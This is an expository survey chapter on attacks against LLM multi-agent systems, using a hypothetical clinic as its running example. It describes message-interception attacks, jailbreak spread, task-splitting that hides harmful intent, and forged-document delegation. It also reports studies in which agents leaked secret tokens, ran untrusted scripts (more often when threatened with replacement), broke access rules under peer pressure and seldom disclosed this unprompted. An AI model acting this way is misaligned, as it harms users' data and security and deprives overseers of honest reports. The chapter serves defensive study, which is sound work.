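In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a more limited attacker, who controls no agent and can only intercept and manipulate the messages sent to one victim agent. The attacker knows the system's task but not which models it uses or how its agents are connected. The researchers have in mind systems whose agents run on different servers and communicate over a network on which someone can eavesdrop.

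The attacker uses a language model of their own, which works in a loop:

1. It reads the messages on their way to the victim.
2. It judges how far its previous instructions have brought the system towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the conversation and the victim's role, and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim replies to its colleagues in good faith, and the attacker reads what comes back.

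If the goal is to stop the system from answering a biology question, for example, the victim might receive a message that the question is risky and that it should not assist.

All agents ran on GPT-4o, in AutoGen and CAMEL. The researchers pursued two goals. In the first, the system had to do something specific. On multiple-choice questions, it had to move the letter of its answer four places along the alphabet, so that A became E. On programming problems, it had to add a function called "safety_check" that in fact scans the names of the user's files and folders. In the second, the system had to refuse to help. These are some of the success rates in AutoGen:

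| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | All connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted answers, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Shifted answers, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| File-scanning code | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, programming | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

The three-agent chain did badly throughout because the third agent, which submitted the answer, received information about the discussion only through the second, which was the victim. Where all agents were connected, a judge read the whole discussion before answering, including messages from agents the attacker had not compromised. That cut the success rate of the shifted answers by about half in AutoGen but by much less in CAMEL, where it was still 68% for biology and 73% for physics.

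The judge gave no such protection against the file-scanning code. He, Lin and colleagues think this is because the extra function doesn't interfere with the solution, so the other agents have no reason to object. A shifted answer, by contrast, contradicts what they have worked out for themselves. If this is right, having several honest agents check a result helps mainly against attacks that change the result, and less against attacks that add something to it. At the clinic, someone would probably be more likely to notice an appointment on the wrong day than an extra recipient on a correct email, because the extra recipient contradicts less of what they already know.

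Digital signatures are well understood and could stop this attacker, because they would let the victim reject messages altered in transit. They would not stop the rented scheduling agent, which would sign its false reports correctly. The experiment is therefore most useful for what it implies about attacks by agents inside the system. An attacker who could influence only one agent's incoming messages, without changing its instructions or model, still succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every configuration, and an attacker who controls the agent outright should do at least as well.

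### How far a compromise spreads

In the experiments described so far, one agent was compromised and the rest remained honest, though misinformed. A compromise can also spread from one agent to another, so that each agent it reaches starts working for the attacker and passes it on. *Agent Smith* (2024), by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, was an early study of this, using agents that could read images as well as text. Its full title claims that a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast", where jailbreaking a model means getting it to disregard its safety training. According to Huang and colleagues, the malicious behaviour spread through the agents' conversations and stored memories.

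A model from epidemiology shows where exponential growth comes from and what stops it. Suppose that a large number of agents meet in random pairs, round after round, and that in each pair one agent asks and the other answers. The infection rate β is the probability that an infected asker infects a healthy answerer. The recovery rate γ is the probability that an infected agent is healthy again by the next round, for example because the malicious item has dropped out of its memory. Let *p* be the share of agents infected now. A healthy agent is the answerer half the time, and its partner is infected with probability *p*, so it catches the infection with probability β*p*/2. The share infected in the next round is therefore, on average,

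*p*′ = *p* + (β/2)·*p*·(1 − *p*) − γ·*p*.

While the infected share *p* is small, (1 − *p*) is close to 1, so each round multiplies *p* by about 1 + β/2 − γ. The infected share grows if β is greater than 2γ and otherwise dies out. If it grows, it levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, where new infections balance recoveries.

If 10 of 1,000 agents are infected, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the infection grows by about 30% a round at first. It reaches about 12% of the agents after 10 rounds and 59% after 20, and settles at 75%. If agents forget faster, so that γ = 0.5, then β is less than 2γ and the number of infected agents shrinks by about a tenth each round, leaving roughly one after 20 rounds. The infection rate is unchanged, so most contacts between an infected asker and a healthy answerer still pass the infection on. A defence can therefore end an epidemic without blocking every transmission, as long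 as it gets β below 2γ.

Lee and Tiwari's simulated town is consistent with this model, since the manipulated memory scores that sustained the infection there amount to a lower γ. But the model assumes random meetings, constant rates and a large population, and it doesn't cover what an infected agent does before it recovers. In the clinic's four-agent system, an infected agent can still send a patient's file to a stranger even when the infection is expected to die out.

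Real agents don't meet at random, so the shape of the network matters. Suppose each handover passes on the infection with probability ½. In a mesh of four agents, an infected agent infects any other directly with probability ½, and indirect routes raise the total somewhat. In a star, an infected outer agent can only reach another outer agent through the centre, so the probability of infecting it is ¼. In a one-way chain of four, the first agent infects the fourth with probability ⅛, and the fourth can't infect any of the others.

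By this measure a chain is the safest arrangement, yet it did worst in Huang and colleagues' experiments and in most of the experiments with altered messages. How far an infection spreads is different from how much damage it does. A chain gives an infection only one route, but every agent further along depends entirely on what the previous agent passes on. A mesh lets the infection reach every agent, but it also lets honest agents contradict it. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier study, NetSafe (Yu and colleagues, 2024), that varied both the number of faulty agents and their arrangement but did not include subjective tasks like translation.

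With newer models, the riskiest arrangement varied by model. Hagag and colleagues gave harmful tasks to systems with no compromised agents and compared arrangements while keeping the agents' roles fixed. With Qwen3-VL, the star was by far the riskiest, with 37% of runs ending in the most harmful of the four outcomes they recorded, against 20% to 21% for the chain and the mesh. With Llama 70B, the mesh was riskiest, at 36%. With GPT-5.4, the figure was at most 3% in every arrangement. Rankings of network shapes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o should therefore be retested before they are applied to a current model.

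### Pressure from other agents

Two experiments from autumn 2026 examined persuasion on newer models. In both, other agents tried to get one honest agent to break a rule it had received in writing.

The company AE Studio ran the first experiment at an internal hackathon sponsored by the nonprofit AI Alignment Foundation, according to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. A coding agent had to repair a broken pricing service. It held a private access token and had explicit instructions to keep it secret. The agent could get the solution from an online forum with 24 other agents, but only after giving up the token and running an installation script from an untrusted source.

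Agents posted the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%. With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. The hostile forum clearly made a difference, but it is harder to tell which part of it did, because neither HeadTopics nor TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports whether agents were also asked for the token on the ordinary forum. If they weren't, the comparison shows mainly that agents hand over secrets when someone asks for them in exchange for help, and the 24 agents may have added little.

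The nine models also differed widely, so the averages depend on which models were tested. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. If those trials were all among the 181, the other models together leaked the token in about 21% of theirs. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have no complete score because their providers' content filters cut their trials short.

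In a further test, the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. With this threat, 34% of agents ran the script, compared with 19% without it. In 49 other runs, the instructions did not mention the forum, but agents still opened it in 80% of the runs and signed up in 59%. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script.

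Few agents told their users what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that had given away the token, 8 mentioned it unprompted and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that had run the script, 15 mentioned it unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. (These counts must include other runs, because 15% and 24% of 181 are only about 27 and 43.) The simplest precaution for operators is to ask each agent at the end of a task whether it shared any secrets.

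In the second experiment, the other agents were the tested agent's teammates, not strangers on a forum with something to offer. Viljami Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The tested agent belonged to a finance team and had to write a report, but a file it needed was in a folder that its instructions prohibited it from accessing. To obey, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Only the tested agent was a language model. The researchers had scripted the teammates' messages, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

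The agent broke the rule less often when teammates urged it to. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without any urging, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and that several of them had already read the file, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when a teammate asked it to return an earlier favour. In reply to one such argument, the agent called the rule "categorical".

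Teammates did sway the agent when they changed their minds. They first posted that they would respect the restriction, and later that they had reconsidered and opened the file, without giving reasons or asking for anything. In an early version of the test, one such reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, the rate rose from 44% with no reversals to 74% with four and 98% with eight. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement looks like new information, while a teammate who argues for a violation from the start is easy to recognise as a source of pressure. The condition in which teammates insisted supports this explanation, because the agent also heard that others had read the file but became more cautious.

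The agent did not mention its teammates' influence in any of the more than 400 violations that followed a reversal. It gave no explanation in about 90% of them, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. An investigator with only that agent's log would miss the cause. Laurmaa contrasts this with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

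Laurmaa's article ends by recommending a Check Point product that blocks forbidden actions by agents. The experiment also has limits. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, a Japanese trade report on the study, cautions that the 98% comes from a single model in one controlled scenario. Laurmaa doesn't name the model. The researchers also tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without any influence, and an undecided agent is the easiest kind to sway. The two baselines, in which no teammate reversed, differ by 11 points (33% and 44%), so small changes to the set-up matter almost as much as one teammate's reversal.

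The rise from 33% to 48% is therefore the relevant result for an attacker with a single compromised member. Reaching 98% took eight teammates out of ten, and an attacker who controls that many has usually succeeded already. The exception is a shared board on which one agent can post under several names, because a single compromised member could then stage all eight reversals.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether asking helps, since the agent often gave up the token when the forum openly required it. However, the studies used different models, and the forum had the solution to the agent's task, while the finance team's agents could offer only arguments and an old favour.

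A preprint from October 2026 by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere combined three influences on an agent: a fellow agent that advises skipping a safety procedure, a stored memory of earlier exceptions, and a superior who says to act now and get approval later. 송 (2026) reports the results in the Seoul Shinmun newspaper article *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*. The team built 16 simulated workplaces with 210 tasks each and compared six recent models. Agents disclosed confidential information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases with none of the three influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three, so the effects do not simply add up.

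In a system with shared memory, a single compromised agent can supply two of these influences. At the clinic, the rented scheduling agent could write in a case note that the practice has emailed complete files before, and a week later advise the mail agent to do it again.

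## Experiments that compare one agent with several

Most of the experiments so far attacked a system of several agents and counted how often the attack worked. The clinic can't tell from that count whether it should have used one agent instead. If a single agent with access to the letters, files, calendar and mail program would have sent the patient's file to the second address just as often, the weakness lies in the language model rather than in the use of four agents. Checking this requires giving both systems the same letters.

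### Four ways in which other agents can matter

Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases by what happens to a failure when the interaction between agents is gone.

| Case | Without the interaction | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays about the same | A single agent would also have emailed the file |
| Amplified | The failure is rarer or does less damage | Shared memory lets a letter that fools one agent affect the others a week later |
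| Created by combination | The failure disappears | Two harmless-looking fragments meet in the case note |
| Meaningful only between agents | The question no longer makes sense | Two agents secretly coordinate their votes |

Researchers can study an inherited, amplified or created failure by removing the interaction between agents and seeing what changes. If the attack also makes sense against a single agent, they do this by running it on one under matched conditions. Secret coordination between voters has no single-agent version, so researchers have to keep the agents and vary the relation between them, for example by cutting the link they use to coordinate.

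As an example of amplification, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that GPT-4o seemed cautious as a single agent in a code-execution task, but that adding other agents raised the risk. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) comes closer to showing a failure created by combining agents. Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all injections, and every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another.

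Few researchers make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations. Of the 21 that studied an inherited or amplified failure, only 6 ran the attack against a single agent. Of the 36 that studied failures with no single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the relation in question. (The groups overlap because some evaluations studied several failures.) The remaining evaluations can show that an attack works, but not that it works because there are several agents.

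Extra agents can also make a system safer. The four cases have no name for this, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it happens.

### One agent against twelve teams

Hagag and colleagues compared one agent with several on three existing sets of harmful tasks written for single agents. BrowserART has 100 tasks in a web browser, such as sending a phishing email. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests to write malware, and OS-Harm has 44 tasks on a desktop computer. The attacker is a malicious user who asks for the harmful result outright.

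The experiment compared one agent with 12 teams on the same tasks, for 13 configurations in total. The teams differed in the agents' roles, how the agents were connected, and what they could see of each other's work. In the simplest teams, an orchestrator directed one executor, giving it a general goal, a detailed plan or one step at a time. In others, the orchestrator directed two to four specialists, each with only some of the tools. For example, a browser specialist might only be able to click, or only to fill in forms.

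The researchers sorted every run into one of four outcomes:

- *Planning refusal:* the system refused before doing anything.
- *Execution refusal:* an agent refused after the work had been handed out.
- *Harmful action:* the system did something harmful but did not finish the task.
- *Harmful task:* the system completed the task.

These are the results with GPT-4o in the browser and in programming:

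| Configuration | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Malware requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 93% | 9.4% |
| One executor, general goal | 5% | 83% | 14.4% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 5% | 93% | 23.1% |
| One executor, step by step | 3% | 93% | 25.0% |
| Two specialists | 38% | 95% | 25.6% |
| Three specialists | 27% | 98% | 23.8% |
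| Four specialists, star | 31% | 98% | 17.5% |
| Four specialists, chain | 16% | 95% | 42.5% |
| Four specialists, mesh | 7% | 81% | 20.6% |

In the browser, the team with two specialists completed almost four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent and did slightly better at ordinary ones. A developer who tested only usefulness would have preferred the more dangerous system. The step-by-step orchestrator completed the smallest share of harmful tasks in the browser, but in programming the same arrangement completed more than twice as many as the single agent.

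Small differences in the table deserve little weight because language models judged the outcomes, sometimes wrongly. Two researchers corrected the errors they found, then spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of those judgements. They corrected those too, but the unchecked logs probably contain errors at a similar rate. Such errors might explain the drop from 10% to 5%, but the drop from 38% to 10% is far too large.

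The desktop results are even weaker. GPT-4o completed two of the harmful tasks (4.5%) alone and four (9.1%) when it worked with four specialists in a star arrangement. It completed only one of 50 ordinary desktop tasks alone and none in any team, so its low completion rate on harmful tasks is little evidence of caution.

Hagag and colleagues conclude that teams are more vulnerable in most configurations. With GPT-4o, the team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons, 8 of them on the desktop.

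### How splitting a task hides its purpose

One browser task was to send an email from a fake vendor that would trick a manager into revealing project details. A single GPT-4o agent recognised the deception and refused. In the team with four specialists, the orchestrator told the form-filling agent to enter an address, then a subject, then a message about an upcoming meeting. It then told the clicking agent to press "Send", and the email went out.

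Each specialist started with an empty context and received only the orchestrator's latest instruction, so the form-filling agent could not know that the vendor was fake. The clinic's mail agent is in the same position when the coordinator tells it to attach a file.

This explains why the specialists complied, but not why the orchestrator often did, since it had read the whole request. The orchestrator refused at the planning stage in 45% of runs, compared with 75% for the single agent. Refusals during execution were rare in both systems (2% and 1%), so most of the difference in harm comes from the orchestrator's lower refusal rate at planning.

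The orchestrator may have refused less often because it was instructed to choose the next specialist and write a specific order, which could lead a model to treat a harmful request as a logistics problem. None of the agents had safety instructions, but the orchestrator and the single agent had different prompts, so the comparison changed the wording of the job as well as the number of agents. A useful control would be a single agent that is told to write orders for specialists who don't exist. If it also refused less often, the wording would be the cause.

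### Links and shared memory

Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences between star, chain and mesh to how much of the task each agent sees. In the browser mesh, every agent could see the user's goal and refuse, and the team completed only 7% of harmful tasks. In the programming chain, the agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order, as in ordinary engineering, so the later agents may have mistaken a malicious request for a normal specification. Only 8% of runs ended in a planning refusal.

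Shared memory, which shows every agent the others' actions and reasoning, mostly didn't help, although it should have if missing context were the main problem. In the star, the harmful completion rate went from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% in programming. In the mesh, the rate fell from 20.6% to 15% in programming, but the number of harmful tasks completed on the desktop rose from six to eight. This test isn't decisive, because a record of what the agents did may not include the user's original words. But it gives developers little reason to expect that more visibility alone will make a system safer.

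Shared memory can still be worth having. In the browser mesh, it raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81% to 98%, while harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%.

### Newer models

The browser tests covered all six models, the desktop tests three and the programming tests two. In the browser, GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of harmful tasks, GPT-5-mini no more than 5% and Claude Sonnet 4 no more than 7%. Qwen3-VL went from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. The step-by-step orchestrator, which did best with GPT-4o, did not protect these two models. Qwen3-VL completed 11% of harmful tasks under it and Llama 70B 31%.

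In programming, GPT-5.4 completed no malware requests alone and at most 2 of 160 in any team. In desktop tests, it completed 5 of 44 harmful tasks alone, 7 with an executor that received a goal or a plan, and 3 with four specialists arranged in a star. The specialists may have completed fewer harmful tasks because they were less capable rather than more cautious, since they also completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, compared with 42% for the single agent.

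The browser figure of 3% also understates the risk, because it excludes runs in which GPT-5.4 did something harmful without finishing the task. This happened in another 25% of runs with an executor that received a detailed plan, compared with 3% when GPT-5.4 worked alone. A payment or an email can do damage even if the rest of the task fails, so the clinic would want to see the rates for both finished and unfinished tasks.

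### Planners and executors in other frameworks

A second comparison had more mixed results. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test framework called SafeAgents and used it to run GPT-4o as a single agent and in five ready-made team designs. Three of the designs have a central orchestrator, and in the other two the agents pass work directly to each other. The table shows how many harmful tasks the single agent and each team completed.

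| Design | Running harmful code (RedCode) | Instructions added to a prompt (ASB) | Harmful web tasks (SafeArena) | Harmful tool use (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, central | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29% |
| LangGraph, central | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19% |
| OpenAI Agents, central | 69.8% | 70.7% | not tested | 20.5% |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73% | 99% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
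| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

The team did less harm than the single agent in 12 of the 19 comparisons. One of the 12 is doubtful because the published outcomes for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113%. Arora and colleagues put more emphasis on the cases where the team did more harm, such as Magentic-One on RedCode. Some of the decreases in harm reflect failed attempts, not refusals. For example, the decentralised LangGraph team tried and failed to complete 41% of the RedCode tasks, compared with 10% for the single agent.

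The researchers also recorded which part of a team refused and whether the rest of the team stopped. They blame some of the harm on very small instructions, such as when Magentic-One's orchestrator tells its web agent to open a site or click a button. On SafeArena, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% for LangGraph, whose central orchestrator hands out larger pieces of work.

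However, most of this gap arose before any agent received an instruction. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of the runs and Magentic-One's stopped 3%. In both systems, the other agents stopped about a third of the runs that got past the planner. The size of the instructions may still matter, because LangGraph's planner had probably already stopped the most obvious cases. But in both this experiment and Hagag and colleagues', the biggest change was in how often the planning agent refused.

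A refusal also has to stop the task. When Magentic-One's planner refused to write a plan, the software had no rule for stopping, so it called the other agents anyway. They usually refused too, but the system should not have depended on that. A developer can fix this with ordinary code that ends the task when the planner refuses.

When Magentic-One ran on a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, its planner stopped none of the AgentHarm tasks, while its other agents stopped 82%. A developer who relied on the planner to catch harmful requests would therefore need to retest it after changing the model.

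*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined planners from an attacker's perspective, testing systems with one planner and one executor on 84 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The attacker is stronger than a malicious user because it can add text to the messages between the agents or rewrite an agent's standing instructions.

In PEAR's tests with GPT-5-mini as planner and GPT-5-nano as executor, adding harmful text to the planner's input succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 61% for the executor's input. Dong and colleagues think a corrupted planner does more damage because its errors affect every later step. Attacking the planner also worked better in most of their other comparisons, but with Gemini models, rewriting the planner's or the executor's instructions to cause harmful actions worked equally well (85%). PEAR has no single-agent runs, so it doesn't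 show whether a team is easier to attack than one agent.

Dong and colleagues varied memory too, but measured only its effect on ordinary tasks. Giving the planner a memory of earlier steps raised the success rate by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Giving the executor one as well usually added little, although one Gemini pair did much better when both agents shared a memory. Developers could therefore often leave executors without a memory with little loss in performance. PEAR does not test whether this would improve security, and Hagag and colleagues' results are too mixed to support a clear prediction.

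### Why no arrangement is safest everywhere

Let *p* be the share of harmful requests that a system refuses at the planning stage, *e* the share of the remaining runs in which an agent refuses later, and *c* the share of the rest that the system manages to complete. Then

harmful tasks completed = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*) × *c*.

Hagag and colleagues' results for GPT-4o break down as follows:

| System | Gets past planning (1 − *p*) | No later refusal (1 − *e*) | Completed (*c*) | Result |
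|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, one agent | 25% | 96% | 42% | 10% |
| Browser, four specialists, star | 55% | 96% | 58% | 31% |
| Browser, four specialists, mesh | 22% | 82% | 39% | 7% |
| Programming, one agent | 16% | 84% | 71% | 9.4% |
| Programming, four specialists, star | 74% | 57% | 41% | 17.5% |
| Programming, four specialists, chain | 92% | 71% | 65% | 42.5% |

Far more requests got past planning in both star architectures than with one agent. In programming, later refusals partly offset this, perhaps because an agent can recognise malware without knowing anything else about the task. An agent told only to click a "Send" button can't tell whether the task is harmful, and the browser specialists caught almost nothing.

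An arrangement can therefore improve one factor and worsen another, and the net effect depends on the task and the model. With Qwen3 30B in Magentic-One, the protection came almost entirely from later refusals. With GPT-5.4, planning refusals were so common that the arrangement hardly affected the completion rate in programming. A more capable team also raises the factor *c* for both harmful and ordinary tasks.

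### A weak reader behind a strong orchestrator

Hagag and colleagues tested only attacks by malicious users, so their results may not apply to the clinic's letter, where the receptionist's request is harmless and the danger is in a document. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied this kind of danger in two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked questions about 180 invented facts recorded in a store of files, and planted forged records that supported the wrong answers. The forgeries contained no instructions. They had the wrong date for what they were supposed to be and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

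A strong model either searched the files itself or had to leave the search to a second agent. The table shows how many of the 180 answers the forgery changed from right to wrong.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with weak reader | Strong model with equal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
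| Codex, false archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weak ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Delegation did almost no damage when the reader was as strong as the orchestrator, so the weak reader accounts for most of the failures.

These results also expose a gap in the four cases, because whether several agents "caused" a failure depends on which single agent they are compared with. The failure here looks as if the combination created it when the comparison is with the strong model alone, but it looks inherited when the comparison is with the weak model alone. With the five forged documents, the team even did better than its reader. Researchers should therefore test both models alone.

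The pattern holds only for forgeries that the strong model can detect. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a false correction notice in 172 of 180 cases, so adding a weak reader could have made the result only slightly worse. Wang and Mannby also prevented the orchestrator from opening the files in Claude Code and told it not to open them in Codex. In normal use, the orchestrator might check the files itself.

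The orchestrator failed partly because the reports it received often left out problems in the documents. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line every time it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned such problems in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator still accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96.

At the clinic, the records agent reads every letter from a stranger, so it is the worst agent to run on a cheaper model. The clinic could check its system by running the same letters through the coordinator's model alone, the records agent's model alone and the full team. A warning may also help. When Wang and Mannby told the system that the files might be unreliable, wrong answers fell from 15 in 40 runs to 1 in 40.

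## Measurements of private data leaking between agents

Most of the failures described so far left a visible trace, such as malware on a computer or a wrong answer. Private data can leak even when a run succeeds, as when the clinic's scheduling agent receives a patient's psychiatric history that it does not need. To count such cases, researchers need to read the messages between agents and have a rule for which transfers are improper.

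### When sharing is improper

Many privacy researchers start from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient expects a family doctor to tell a cardiologist about an irregular pulse, but not to tell the patient's bank. The same sentence can therefore be harmless in one message and a violation in another, and a filter that only looks for medical terms can't tell the two apart.

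Data minimization is a narrower rule under which each recipient, even one inside the same organisation, gets only what the task requires. European data protection law contains such a rule, and the "minimum necessary" standard for American health data is another.

### A test for every channel

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, turned data minimization into a test. Each of their scenarios has a vault *V* of private fields and an allowed set *A*, which contains the few fields the task needs. Data can leave an agent through seven channels: the final answer, messages to other agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, system logs and stored files. A leak occurs if some field *v* is in *V* but not in *A*, and for some channel *C*

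sim(*v*, content of *C*) > τ.

Here sim measures how closely the text in the channel matches the field, and the researchers set the threshold τ to 0.72.

Suppose the clinic's vault holds a patient's name, specialty, deadline, date of birth, insurance number, suspected heart rhythm disorder and past treatment for anxiety. Only the first three may be shared. The coordinator writes to the scheduling agent that Ms Keller needs a cardiology appointment within 14 days for a suspected arrhythmia, preferably early in the day because waiting makes her nervous. The suspected arrhythmia is a clear leak. The remark about her nervousness only hints at the anxiety treatment, so whether it counts as a leak depends on the value of τ. The run fails the test because of the arrhythmia leak, even if the email Ms Keller later receives leaks nothing.

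The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The typical vault has 29 fields, of which 3 are allowed. Two specialists in each area rated how necessary every field was, and a field was allowed only if both rated it at least probably required.

A run counts as leaking if it reveals even one forbidden field. If each of 26 forbidden fields had an independent 4.4% chance of leaking, 69% of runs would leak. Real leaks are not independent, because an agent that pastes in a whole record reveals many fields at once. The benchmark's main figures do not distinguish such a run from one that leaks a single field.

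El Yagoubi and colleagues looked for leaks in three ways. They planted unique marker strings in the vaults and searched for them, matched patterns such as social security numbers, and had a language model look for paraphrases. The language model found 82% of the leaks. For example, "being treated for diabetes" reveals a diagnosis without containing its code, so a filter that searches for codes would miss it. The paper's counts for the three methods add up to 226 leaks, but about 3,400 runs leaked through messages, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 82% is therefore best read as a share of a sample.

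### Cleaner answers, leakier messages

The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After they excluded 21 incomplete runs, 4,979 pairs remained. The single agent leaked private data in 43.2% of its final answers, and the two-agent system did so in 27.2%. But messages between the two agents leaked private data in 68.8% of runs, and shared memory did in 46.7%. At least one of these three channels leaked in 68.9% of runs.

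| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages leaked | Leaking runs that a check of the final answer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper. El Yagoubi and colleagues state that an inspector who reads only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. By their definition, however, this is the share of all runs, including those without any leak, in which the final answer was clean but another channel leaked. There were 2,076 such runs out of about 3,430 that leaked somewhere, so the inspector would miss roughly 61% of leaking runs. The abstract therefore understates the paper's strongest finding. The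 inspector misses the largest share of leaks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most careful model, because its final answers seldom contain private data.

Nearly every run with a leak in the final answer also had one in the messages. Reading the messages would therefore have caught almost every run that leaked data, at least in these scenarios.

The comparison with a single agent is less informative. The single agent's 43.2% counts only leaks in final answers, while the two-agent system's 68.9% also counts leaks through two channels that a single agent doesn't have. The two-agent system leaked less in final answers, although El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that its more structured prompts may explain this. The main comparison also leaves out some channels that a single agent does have, such as calls to outside tools. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents passed private data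 to such tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

In the main test, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one, so attacks made almost no difference. In a smaller test of four frameworks, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of ordinary runs. The paper attributes the higher rate in the main test to the attacks, but that can't be right, because the rate was about as high without an attacker. The cause must lie in the scenarios or the set-up. The reported attack success rate of 80% has a similar weakness, because it counts any leak in an attacked run, including those that would have happened anyway.

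All five models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The leaks occur because agents pass along a whole file when they hand a task to another agent. This behavior may be harder to train away than rude or dangerous answers, because the extra information often helps the receiving agent.

### Breach or exposure

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between a breach of the minimization rule, a higher risk of later theft, and an actual disclosure to an unauthorised party. Their benchmark measures the first, though the word "leak" obscures this. The 68.8% figure is therefore a rate of exposure, and would be a rate of disclosure only if the messages crossed a trust boundary, for example if a supplier hosted the scheduling agent.

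The paper is also inconsistent about what agents may share internally. In the text, each channel has its own allowed fields, so the scheduling agent may receive a name. In a table of definitions, the entire vault is off limits for internal messages, and a coordinator could hardly delegate any task without a violation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 28.1% suggests that the scoring followed the more lenient rule, since the strict one should have produced rates near 100% for every model. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should first settle which rule applies, because the choice could change the main result by tens of percentage points.

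### What defences cost

The researchers tested common defences on a separate set of scenarios without attackers. They chose tasks that involve a lot of disclosure. In these tasks, final answers leaked private data more often than internal channels did, even without a defence.

| Defence | Final answer leaked | Messages or memory leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
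| Separate roles | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final answer | 1% | 31% |
| Llama Guard (filter model) | 6% | 30% |
| Prompt Guard (filter model) | 8% | 29% |

The filters worked only where their designers had placed them. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built an interceptor that applies the same kind of filter to messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That is a small drop, but the interceptor relied on a list of the fields allowed in each channel, and a clinic would have to write such a list for every kind of task. When the researchers instead prohibited all sharing of sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, agents completed only 35% to 65% of the tasks.

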